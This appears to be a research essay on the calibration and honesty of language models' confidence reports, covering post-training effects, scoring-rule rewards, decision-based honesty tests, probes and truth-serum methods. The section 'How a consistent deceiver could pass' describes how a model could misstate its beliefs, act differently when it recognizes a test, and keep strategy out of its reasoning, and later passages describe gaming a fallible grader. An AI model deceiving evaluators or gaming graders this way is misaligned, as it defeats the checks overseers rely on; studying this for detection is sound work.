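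A model that is 60% confident in an answer can always give that answer without lying, and it may still represent the 60% internally. But its repeated samples will agree 100% of the time, and the token probability of an answer given without reasoning will also be 100%. Both measures will also be 100% for an answer the model is 95% confident in, so neither can show which of the two answers is more likely to be right.

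Training usually stops before this point. If *p* is a logistic function of a score *z* inside the model, the average reward rises with *z* at a rate of 0.2*p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks as *p* approaches 1. For a belief of 51%, the factor is 0.02 instead of 0.2, so probabilities on the most uncertain questions move towards certainty more slowly and can still help to identify errors for a while. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for the highest average reward can in practice concentrate much of a model's probability on single outputs.

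Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, has a similar effect for a different reason. Its loss for a pair is

−log σ(β*m*)

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant that developers choose, and *m* is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. If A is the preferred answer in 60% of the pairs and B in the rest, the average loss is lowest where σ(β*m*) = 0.6, so *m* = 0.405/β. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses β = 0.05, which makes *m* about 8.1. A model that began by answering A 60% of the time would then answer A more than 99.9% of the time. The logarithmic score is still at work here, but it elicits how often people prefer A, and the small β turns a mild preference into near-certainty about the answer.

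### Calibration before and after post-training

Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to make a model useful. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the usual reference for how post-training affects calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that tuning on instructions and human feedback harms calibration even when accuracy improves. Human feedback may itself contribute to the harm because the programs that stand in for human raters during training often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are right, according to research summarized in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

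More recent studies have tested the stages of post-training separately. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers, again with log loss), and a version with DPO on top. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. *Know When You're Wrong* reports the same pattern for Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated probabilities, and both DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data made the calibration worse. DPO also needs rejected answers, which here were random wrong options or, for mathematics and trivia, an empty reply.

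Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed Llama 3.1 8B through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with a correctness-only reward. At every stage, the model gave more wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. Confidence also rose for right answers, but wrong ones made up a growing share of the very confident answers. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether tuned models were more or less accurate than base models, so only the direction of these changes is reliable.

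Tuned models make confident errors more often than base models, partly because they are prompted in a chat format and token probability is sensitive to context. When Huang and colleagues gave tuned models the plain prompt that they used for base models, confident errors became rarer but remained more common than in the base models, so the new weights must also contribute.

Repeated sampling did not avoid the problem. Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers fairly well in base models but hardly better than chance in tuned ones. The drop may be exaggerated if this test, like the resampling experiment it was part of, covered only answers with very high token probability, which leave little uncertainty to detect. But the drop fits the 60/40 argument, because a model that has learned to commit to one answer will usually repeat it across samples.

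Reinforcement learning alone clearly raises a model's confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with GRPO raised its average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and reduced the variance from 0.006 to about 0.001. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that after GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's token probabilities were higher for both right and wrong responses, and the gap between the two was narrower. The narrower gap makes errors harder to pick out, whereas researchers could have corrected the probabilities afterwards if all of them had been too high by the same factor.

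### When reasoning settles the answer first

Reasoning can push token probability towards 1 without any post-training, because the chain has already determined the answer by the time the model states it. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) sampled many chains of reasoning from models before reinforcement learning and recorded the probability of each final answer. The probability was almost always high, so there were no chains with well-calibrated probabilities for reinforcement learning to strengthen. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the models were more accurate but still overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy less but calibration much more, even on unfamiliar kinds of data.

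Agreement between samples can also understate how likely an answer is to be right. In tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, base models that reasoned through grade-school math problems were underconfident by this measure. The most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of samples gave it. We would expect this if slips in arithmetic lead to many different wrong answers while sound reasoning keeps leading to the same right one. An answer that appears in 50% of the samples can then be nearly certain to be right. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on grade-school problems, but overconfident on a set made up mostly of competition problems. A single correction for agreement after reasoning would therefore fail on one set or the other.

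### Scoring the probability of the sampled answer

Developers can also treat the answer's probability as a report and score it. The program samples an answer and gives it a reward of *c* − *p*, where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *p* is the probability the model gave that answer. The reward for a right answer is larger when *p* is low, and the penalty for a wrong answer is larger when *p* is high.

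Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give a short derivation of what this reward teaches. Let *pₐ* be the probability of option *a*, and *cₐ* be 1 if that option is right and 0 otherwise. The basic reinforcement learning update treats the reward as a fixed number and moves the model's parameters in the direction of reward × ∇log *pₐ*, where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters. Averaged over the options the model might sample, the update is

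Σ *pₐ*(*cₐ* − *pₐ*) ∇log *pₐ* = Σ (*cₐ* − *pₐ*) ∇*pₐ* = −½ ∇ Σ (*pₐ* − *cₐ*)²

The first equality holds because *pₐ* ∇log *pₐ* = ∇*pₐ*, and the second follows from the chain rule. The last sum is the Brier score summed over all options, so on average the update lowers one-half times the Brier score.

In the 60/40 example, suppose the model answers A with probability 80%. The average reward is then 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for answering A and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for answering B, so training shifts probability from A to B. The shift stops when the probability of A reaches 60%, because both average rewards are then zero.

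The average reward is highest at 55%, halfway between the 60% belief and an even split. It is 0.005 there and zero at 60%, so a respondent who chose *p* to maximise the average reward would report 55% instead of 60%. Training arrives at 60% only because the update ignores the effect of *p* on the reward itself. The reward is therefore not incentive compatible by itself, and honesty depends on pairing it with this particular update.

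A design that looks safer fails badly. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, analyses what happens when the reward is the Brier score of the sampled answer's own probability, 1 − (*c* − *p*)². Take three options:

| Option | Probability | Reward 1 − (*c* − *p*)² | Reward *c* − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 50% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Likely wrong answer | 40% | 0.84 | −0.4 |
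| Unlikely wrong answer | 10% | 0.99 | −0.1 |

The unlikely wrong answer gets the best Brier reward because 10% was a good forecast for it, and the update then makes that answer more likely. With only two options, the Brier rewards are always equal, so the model learns nothing. In one run, this reward cut accuracy on questions about how positive a text was from 63.6% to 11.1%. RLCR avoids this problem because its model writes the confidence separately from the answer.

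Yuan also compared rewards on a version of Qwen3-0.6B that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. This model picks from lettered options without writing any reasoning. The table gives the ECE averaged over four unfamiliar sets of questions. The last column gives the ECE after Yuan corrected each model with a single setting, fitted on familiar questions, that flattens or sharpens all its probabilities.

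| Further training | ECE | ECE after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.121 |
| Log loss on the right answers | 0.171 | 0.123 |
| Correctness-only reward | 0.248 | 0.146 |
| *c* − *p* reward | 0.153 | 0.119 |

Accuracy on familiar questions was about the same in every row. The *c* − *p* reward avoided the damage caused by the correctness-only reward but did not improve on the starting model. The correction shrank the gap between the two rewards from 0.095 to 0.027, so most of the damage came from probabilities that were uniformly too high.

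Gan and colleagues had slightly better results with *c* − *p*. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model reached an ECE of 0.076, compared with 0.093 when they trained it directly on log loss plus the Brier score, and accuracy was almost identical (71.7% and 72.0%). The ECE was lower in all three repetitions. But both versions used the direct loss for the same first 200 training steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward would work from the start.

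Antunes and colleagues see little reason to use the reward when the right answers are known, because training directly on the scoring rule has the same optimum without sampling noise. The reward is useful when only the chosen answer gets feedback. For example, an office that sends a court letter to the wrong department learns that the choice was wrong, but not which department was right.

Neither experiment covers free-text answers or written reasoning. In a free-text answer, *p* would be the probability of one particular wording. If the model reasoned in writing before answering, that reasoning would already have pushed *p* close to 1.

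### Teaching a model to state its own agreement

An answer's average token probability over many chains of reasoning equals the share of samples that give that answer. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) proved this for choices from a fixed set of options at temperature 1. In an experiment from the paper, where a model played shoppers facing different prices, averaging the probabilities needed about a twentieth of the computation that counting choices did. Averaging should reduce computation less after long reasoning, because the probabilities are then close to 0 or 1 and add little information beyond the choice itself.

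No such theorem links the number a model states to what it chooses. In the experiment on response formats, stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether the model answered or passed.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tried to use training to create the missing link between a model's stated confidence and the agreement among its sampled answers. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B and measured how well the answers agreed. They then calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained each model to state this accuracy as its confidence in its most common answer. The trained model can state its confidence in a single response.

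On new questions of the same kinds, the ECE of GPT-4.1-mini fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17, while accuracy stayed about the same. On grade-school mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. An overconfident model with an ECE of 0.75 gets at most a quarter of its answers right, so GPT-4.1-mini was probably answering without working the problems out. Calibration improved less on medical and legal questions.

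The team also had the models choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training on stated numbers did not reliably improve these choices, or vice versa, but training on both together gave broader gains. The models had probably learned something closer to two separate skills, because if both responses drew on a single internal estimate, learning to use it better for one should have helped with the other.

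Converting agreement to accuracy protects this method from some effects of post-training. If the targets were raw agreement, a model that always repeats itself would learn to state 100%. With the conversion, it learns to state its average accuracy. But if the model has a 60% belief in its answer to one question and a 95% belief in its answer to another, and repeats both answers every time, the two questions get the same target, and no conversion based on agreement alone can separate them.

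## How can honesty be tested when the belief cannot be seen?

In the Pittsburgh experiment, the researchers knew what participants ought to believe because they had just told them the odds. Nobody has that knowledge about a model's own answers, and the model's samples may all agree whether its belief is 60% or 95%. The model's decisions are another source of evidence. If a model gives every patient a 30% chance of being ill, but the patients it chooses for treatment are mostly the ones who are ill, its reports have left out information about who is ill.

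Yamin and colleagues turned this idea into two tests that assume almost nothing about the model's preferences. They ask the model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, because stating a belief may change the choice a person makes next. They compare the reported probability, the decision and the true outcome over many cases.

### Does the decision reveal more than the report?

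Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. The model also diagnoses the disease in 40 of the patients and clears the other 60. If 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 are ill, the rate is 30% in both groups, so the decisions add no information about who is ill. If 20 of the 40 and 10 of the 60 are ill, the rates are 50% and 17%, so the model could tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones but reported the same chance for all of them.

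Yamin and colleagues call a report sufficient if, among cases with the same report, the decision is unrelated to the outcome:

P(decision | report, outcome) = P(decision | report)

An honest respondent meets this condition because her choice depends on the patient only through her belief. She may treat two patients differently out of habit or by chance when she believes the same about both, but those differences won't systematically track which one is ill. A doctor who is honestly mistaken also passes, because her belief doesn't have to be accurate. A model that sometimes believes 30% and sometimes 90%, but always reports 60%, can be perfectly calibrated and still fail once its decisions depend on those beliefs.

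### Do choices move with the report?

A model that reported random numbers and made random decisions would pass the sufficiency test, because its decisions would carry no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require that a model's choices shift steadily with its report.

With two possible decisions, this means that the model diagnoses more often as the reported probability rises. With a third, such as deferring to someone else, the researchers need to know which decisions suit a patient who is likely to be ill. Let *dₐ* be how much more decision *a* is worth if the patient is ill than if she is healthy, and *qₐ* how often the respondent makes that decision at belief *p*. The condition, called monotonicity, is that the average

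Σ *qₐdₐ*

never falls as *p* rises. The proof compares two beliefs, *p* and a higher *p*′, with choice frequencies *q* and *q*′. The respondent picks the frequencies that maximize expected value minus some cost, which can stand for habit, caution or the effort of choosing. At *p* she does at least as well with *q* as with *q*′, and at *p*′ at least as well with *q*′ as with *q*. Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves

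(*p*′ − *p*)(Σ *q*′*ₐdₐ* − Σ *qₐdₐ*) ≥ 0

so the average cannot be lower at the higher belief.

The researchers don't know the values *dₐ*, so they search for the set most favorable to the model. The model therefore fails only if no preferences would explain its choices. Choices that never change also satisfy a weak version of the condition, so only strict monotonicity, where the average rises whenever the choices differ, is good evidence that the reported belief guides the choices.

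Without assumptions about preferences, these data can be used to test only whether the report is sufficient and whether the decisions are monotonic. If the report is sufficient, the data consist of how often each outcome and each decision occurs with each report. The outcomes show how accurate the reports are, but an honest report can have any level of accuracy. If the decisions are monotonic, some set of preferences explains them. Yamin and colleagues proved that when both conditions hold, a nearly rational decision maker who truly believes the reported probabilities could produce exactly the same data.

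The proof requires that the preferences depend only on the decision and the outcome, not on the individual patient. Otherwise, we could explain any model's behaviour by saying that it wanted to make exactly the decisions it made. Wilder notes more generally in *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalize any behaviour, so researchers have to assume some standard of rationality.

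### The medical experiments

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to the same four diagnostic tasks they had used to compare scoring rules in the prompt. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Two tasks, heart disease and diabetes, used real records, and the other two used an expert's statistical models of fever and crying in children.

A statistical test rejected sufficiency in all 16 combinations of model and task. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the report alone, then from the report and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error of the prediction.

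| Model | Reduction, average of four tasks | Reduction, heart disease | Tasks with strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% | 2 of 4 |

The average reductions are small for the stronger models, and the 95% interval lies entirely above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. For DeepSeek-R1 on crying, the interval lies below zero, so adding the decision made the prediction slightly worse. But on heart disease, even the best model's decisions contained a tenth more information by this measure than its reports did. Recalibrating the reports did not restore sufficiency, and could not have, because it gives two patients with the same report the same new number.

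Strict monotonicity held in 9 of the 16 combinations, and another 6 were compatible with weak monotonicity. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated monotonicity. No model was strictly monotone on diabetes.

The researchers also checked whether the models' probabilities obeyed the laws of probability, for instance whether the chance of illness equalled its average over the possible further findings. The models typically did much worse than a statistical baseline, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check. Incoherent probabilities can still be honest, because a respondent may sincerely act on inconsistent beliefs.

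A failure of sufficiency rules out one innocent explanation, that the model reports its whole belief and the belief is merely wrong, but it doesn't show that the model is hiding anything. Stated probabilities vary when a prompt is repeated, so two patients may get the same number by chance even if the model generally rates one as more likely to be ill. A decision made in a separate conversation would then reveal the difference. Rounding has a similar effect, since beliefs of 78% and 82% may both be reported as 80%.

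### One belief behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for such noise by treating the belief as a hidden number that every response reflects imperfectly. They test whether a single number per case can explain many different responses. Nine models judged whether patients had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which way social science experiments had turned out. Each model saw 500 cases per topic, and for each case it gave three probability judgements and made 13 decisions.

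The statistical model makes the chance of choosing an action, such as screening a patient, rise with the hidden belief *z*:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*, with β above zero

The researchers inferred *z* from the probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Representing the belief with two numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions. In the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much poorer summaries.

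Once Smolin and Wilder accounted for the inferred belief, the capable models' decisions contained little further information about the outcome, less than 5% on their relative measure. This test is easier to pass than the original because they inferred the belief from all 16 responses, including the decision under test. Still, the result suggests that much of what a single report leaves out is noise.

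Some of that noise comes from reasoning. In another experiment, two models wrote several chains of reasoning about the same case and gave several probabilities after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the chains. A model that reasons again in a second conversation may therefore reach a different belief, and its decision there can disagree with an earlier report that was honest. Asking for the report and the decision in one conversation avoids this but lets the report influence the decision. Copying one chain of reasoning into two conversations, and asking for the report in one and the decision in the other, reduces both problems.

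Smolin and Wilder also gave the models preferences to act on. They might tell a model that it should screen a patient if the chance of disease is at least 20%, that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet gains 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise. Each instruction implies that the model should act when the chance of disease is above 20%. The researchers could then compare this threshold with the one the model used.

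The comparison can expose a fixed exaggeration, which checks of sufficiency and monotonicity miss. If a model reports 40% whenever it believes 20%, it will follow an instruction to screen at 20% by screening patients it has rated at 40% or more. The statistical model assumes that stated probabilities equal beliefs on average, so the exaggeration would appear as a threshold of 40% under all three instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models shown, came closest to the instructed thresholds. The weaker models' thresholds differed between equivalent instructions and were often higher for bets, which suggests that these models were reacting to the wording. The same shift under every instruction would be harder to interpret, because an overly cautious model would also produce it.

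### Will the model stand by its answer?

Kumaran, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared stated confidence with both the truth and a later decision. The models first answered a question, then rated their confidence without knowing that a decision would follow. In a separate request they saw their answer again and chose between showing it to a user and abstaining. The decision–truth gap is

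AUROC for predicting whether the model abstains − AUROC for predicting whether the answer is right

Across four models that answered without reasoning and two sets of multiple-choice questions, the median gap was 0.13 when the models chose among ten labels and 0.20 when they gave a number. For calibrated token probability, the median gap was 0.02, which was not reliably different from zero. Across four reasoning models and four sets of questions, the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. The pattern held under a different prompt, which cut GPT-4o's abstentions on factual questions from 72% to 35%.

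If an honest and perfectly calibrated model abstains below a confidence threshold, its confidence can predict abstention better than correctness. This gap therefore doesn't show that stated confidence is about something other than being right. Suppose a model is 90% confident in half of its answers and 50% confident in the rest, is right exactly that often, and abstains whenever it is 50% confident. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.74, because some confident answers are wrong and some doubtful ones are right. The gap of 0.26 is as large as any that Kumaran found.

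Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that token probability could predict, then tested whether the remainder predicted abstention and correctness. It predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC of about 0.65, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed from token probability everything that stated confidence could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

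This result makes it unlikely that the extra component of stated confidence is additional knowledge about the answer, but it doesn't exclude the threshold explanation as fully as Kumaran suggests. Kumaran assumes that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the noise would predict nothing. That is true if the model uses the underlying estimate to decide whether to abstain. But if it abstains whenever the noisy estimate falls too low, the noise will predict abstention but not correctness, which is the observed pattern.

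Suppose a model becomes confident in a wrong answer because the answer is fluent, so it reports high confidence and stands by the answer. The report is mistaken but honest, because it matches the belief the model acts on. Stated confidence will then predict whether the model stands by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. That is a good reason not to treat stated confidence as the chance of being right, but it is not evidence of dishonesty.

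The analysis is also weaker for reasoning models, because the token probability of their final answer is a poor measure of the evidence behind it. In four of the seven combinations where both signals were available, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did.

### What the activations add

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for the belief more directly. Kumaran trained two linear probes on activity in Gemma 4 31B, recorded just after the model answered and before it had seen any mention of abstaining. One probe predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.66, and the other predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. The two relied on almost perpendicular directions. Activity recorded at the end of the question, before the answer, predicted abstention with an AUROC of only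 0.68. Whether the model would stand by its answer was therefore largely settled just after it answered. Its reports reflected only part of this, since all the outward measures of confidence together predicted abstention with an AUROC about 0.12 lower than the probe's.

A probe can extract information that the model doesn't use, so Kumaran also changed the model's activity. He took the difference in activity between trials with high and low stated confidence, removed the part it shared with token probability, and added the rest while the model was deciding whether to abstain. Pushing the activity towards low confidence made the model abstain more often than normal. The opposite push had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. This is good evidence that something specific to stated confidence can influence the decision, but only for one model. In Gemma 3,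 the patterns for stated confidence and token probability were too similar to separate. The added pattern may also contain a simple inclination to abstain, as in the earlier steering experiment.

Other probes show that models contain information about accuracy that their stated confidence leaves out. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes outperformed stated confidence in all three subject areas. On factual recall and logical reasoning, they nearly halved the calibration error and raised the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance.

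Such results can't show that a model is withholding a belief, because the researchers trained the probes on whether answers were correct. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model is calculating from corrupted input, emphasizes that decoding a model's internal state doesn't guarantee that one can predict its behaviour. A probe trained on the model's own decisions comes closer to measuring a belief, but it can also pick up preferences.

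### Bets against a stated belief

A bet seems to offer a simpler test. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models for the probability of events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet up to $100. If the model believes *p* and the market price is *m*, it should bet on the event when *p* is above *m* and against it when *p* is below. A bettor with logarithmic utility should stake the fraction

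(*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

on the event. With a belief of 55.4% and a price of 45.4%, that is 18.3% of the money.

No model bet in the direction of its belief more than 79% of the time, whether the researchers measured belief by stated confidence or token probability. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against their beliefs in a majority of cases. With logarithmic utility, most models' stakes were further from the best stake than a stake of zero would have been. Inability to calculate explains little of this, at least for the stronger models. Given a fair coin and a market price of 25% or 75%, GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models placed perfect bets, and every model except Gemma 2 chose the right side.

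However, the bets do not show that the stated beliefs were dishonest. The models reported their beliefs before seeing the market price and placed their bets after seeing it. The price is evidence, so they had reason to revise their beliefs. Such a revision can explain a smaller stake but not a bet in the opposite direction. A model that gives an event a 60% chance, sees a price of 45% and revises to 50% should still bet on the event.

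In the betting prompt, the model was also told to form its own estimate first, so it may have reasoned its way to a new belief. The prompt's example showed a bet on "Yes", which may have encouraged the model to bet the same way. If a model's bets match its belief less than half the time, random noise cannot fully explain the result, because noise alone would produce a match about half the time. Something systematic in the prompt or the model must have changed the direction of the bets, and the researchers could have looked for it by asking for the probability again just before the bet.

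Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong, and checked whether they defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. This resembles the monotonicity test. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always defended answers more often as their token probability rose, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44 on average. Results varied widely by subject. On obscure facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89, so it gave up its confident answers most readily.

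Tests that infer a model's beliefs from its decisions need those decisions to vary. In RiskEval, models kept answering almost regardless of the penalty for a wrong answer, so their choices provide little evidence about their beliefs.

### How a consistent deceiver could pass

Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough deceiver would pass their tests, though it doesn't have to be very sophisticated. Suppose a model always reports 60% when it believes 30%, 80% when it believes 50%, and 95% when it believes 80%. Each report still corresponds to exactly one belief, so it loses no information and remains sufficient. The reports also keep the same order as the beliefs, so choices still move steadily with the report. If the model treats patients when its belief is at least 50%, it will look like an honest but cautious doctor who treats only at 80% or above.

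A model could pass the tests even if it reported 20% when it believed 80%, and 80% when it believed 20%. The tests don't specify the respondent's preferences, so the data would also fit an honest respondent who prefers to treat healthy people. The table compares several kinds of report, assuming that the model's other behaviour follows its belief unless otherwise noted.

| Report | Sufficiency | Monotonicity | Known decision threshold |
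|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a mistaken belief | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Gives one number for several beliefs | Fails | Tells little | Fails |
| Varies by chance around the belief | Fails | Usually passes | Blurred |
| Exaggerates by a fixed rule | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Reverses high and low | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Is false, but the model acts on it throughout the test | Passes | Passes | Passes |

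Comparing a model's reports with outcomes doesn't show whether the reports match its beliefs. If events rated at 95% happen 80% of the time, the model may be exaggerating a belief of 80% or sincerely reporting a belief of 95%. A known decision threshold can separate these explanations, but only if the model follows the instructions.

As the last row of the table shows, no outside test can distinguish a model that believes 30% from one that believes 80% but reports 30% and decides as if the chance were 30%. The deceptive model must give up the decisions that its real belief would support, but if it recognizes the test, it can do this only during the test and act on its real belief elsewhere. The proof from Yamin and colleagues applies only to the kinds of cases they tested, so a clean result gives no information about other kinds.

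A model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal that it is shading its reported confidence, even when this can't be detected from its behaviour because the behaviour is consistent. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models debated each other and bet on winning. Where a model's private reasoning contained a probability, its bet differed from that probability in 20.4% of cases when bets were public, compared with 9.4% in debates between different models without public bets. Some models wrote that they were adjusting the bet for strategic reasons. But under half of the private reasoning contained a number, and this method would have missed a model that kept its strategy out of its written reasoning.

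### Models trained on scoring rules

No published sufficiency test appears to cover models trained with scoring-rule rewards, but there is a theoretical reason to expect these models to do better. When a model's decision helps to predict the outcome, the model could have lowered its Brier loss by including that information in its report. Yamin and colleagues measured this missed improvement as the reduction in squared error beyond what recalibration could achieve. Training with the Brier score rewards the model for making the improvement, provided the process that produces the reported number has access to the information.

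The reward does not depend on whether the model's own decisions follow the confidence it reports. In the training method of Wu and colleagues, a program makes the decision for the model. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) does the same with its RLCR baseline, using an outside threshold to turn the confidence into a decision. These results show that the reported confidence is useful to a program, but they don't test what the model would do if it had to choose for itself.

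Training can also directly target the choice to answer or abstain. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a version of Qwen3-4B learned to answer only above a confidence level given in the prompt. As this level rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from 68% to 81%. Models trained with three other methods barely changed. The 81% accuracy is still too low for the 90% level, since a model that answered only when it had at least a 90% chance of being right would be right at least 90% of the time. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model's stated confidence would match its choices. To find out, researchers would have to train a model on a scoring rule, then ask it for decisions that the training never rewarded.

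## Can truthful reports be rewarded when the answer is never checked?

A scoring rule needs an outcome, but many questions people ask models never get one. For example, nobody will establish whether a summary was fair, or whether a lawsuit the client never filed would have succeeded. To reward honesty on such questions, developers can replace the outcome with the judgment of a fallible grader, often another model, or they can compare several respondents' reports with one another.

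### What a fallible grader rewards

Suppose a grader approves 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that believes its answer is right with probability *p* should expect approval with probability

*g* = 0.95*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.20 + 0.75*p*

If the developers apply the Brier score to the grader's verdict, the proof that honesty minimizes the expected loss still works, but with *g* in place of *p*, so the best report is *g*, the chance that the grader approves.

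| Belief that the answer is right | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 27.5% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 100% | 95% |

Bani-Harouni and colleagues define perfect calibration as a match between stated confidence and the chance that the judging function returns 1. If researchers also test the model with the flawed grader, its ECE can be zero even though it reports 20% confidence in answers it can identify as wrong.

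More can go wrong when the same reward also trains the answer. RLCR subtracts the Brier loss from a reward for being right, so a model that forecasts the grader perfectly earns *g*² on average, where *g* is the chance that the grader approves the answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.42. A wrong answer that is persuasive enough to win approval 90% of the time earns 0.81, and the model does best by stating 90% confidence in it.

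A grader's errors can also depend on the questions. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and adjusted it using 1,024 labelled answers. They used this probability as the only reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as training with the answer key (76.9%). But on problems that the small model mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 28%, while 17% of the answers were right. The experiment trained the model's answers, not its stated confidence, but if stated confidence had been scored against that judge, the model would have learned to overstate it on those problems.

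Developers who know a grader's error rates can correct for them. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) showed this for strictly proper scoring rules in general. With the Brier score and the grader above, developers can count an approval as 0.80/0.75 ≈ 1.07 instead of 1, and a rejection as −0.20/0.75 ≈ −0.27 instead of 0. The average of these values is exactly *p*, so the model again scores best by reporting its belief.

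The correction fails if the grader's error rates change. If the model learns to write wrong answers that the grader approves half the time, it gets the highest expected reward by reporting 40% confidence in an answer it knows is wrong.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Without a grader, a researcher could simply pay respondents for giving the same answer. But anyone who suspects that they are in a minority then has a reason to lie. In 2004 Dražen Prelec, a professor at MIT, published a way around this called the Bayesian truth serum. It has three steps:

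1. Each respondent gives an answer.
2. Each respondent also predicts what share of the respondents will give each answer.
3. The researcher pays more for answers that prove more common than the respondents predicted, and for accurate predictions.

Let *fₖ* be the actual share of respondents who give answer *k*, *mₖ* the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *yⱼ* one respondent's own prediction for answer *j*. A respondent who gives answer *k* scores

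log(*fₖ*/*mₖ*) + Σ *fⱼ* log(*yⱼ*/*fⱼ*), summed over all answers *j*

The first part rewards the answer. The second is a logarithmic score for the prediction and is highest when the prediction matches the actual shares. The researcher can calculate both without knowing the truth.

In an invented example, 100 experts judge whether an unsigned painting is genuine or fake. The artist is hard to recognize, so only 40% of experts would call a genuine painting genuine, while 10% would call a fake genuine. The experts all know these rates and, before looking, consider the two possibilities equally likely. An expert who judges the painting genuine should put the chance that it is genuine at 80%, so she predicts that 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of the experts will call it genuine. One who judges it fake should put that chance at 40%, so she predicts that 22% will call it genuine.

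Suppose 40 experts say "genuine" and 60 say "fake". With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Answer | Actual share | Mean prediction | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 40% | 26% | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Fake | 60% | 73% | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.28 |

The minority scores higher because it is larger than the experts predicted. Nobody knows this in advance, but an expert who judges the painting genuine expects to gain 0.17 points by saying so and lose 0.12 by saying "fake". An expert who judges it fake expects to gain 0.02 points by saying so and lose 0.33 by saying "genuine". If the researcher instead rewarded experts for matching another expert, one who judges the painting genuine would do better by lying, because "fake" has a 66% chance of a match and "genuine" only 34%.

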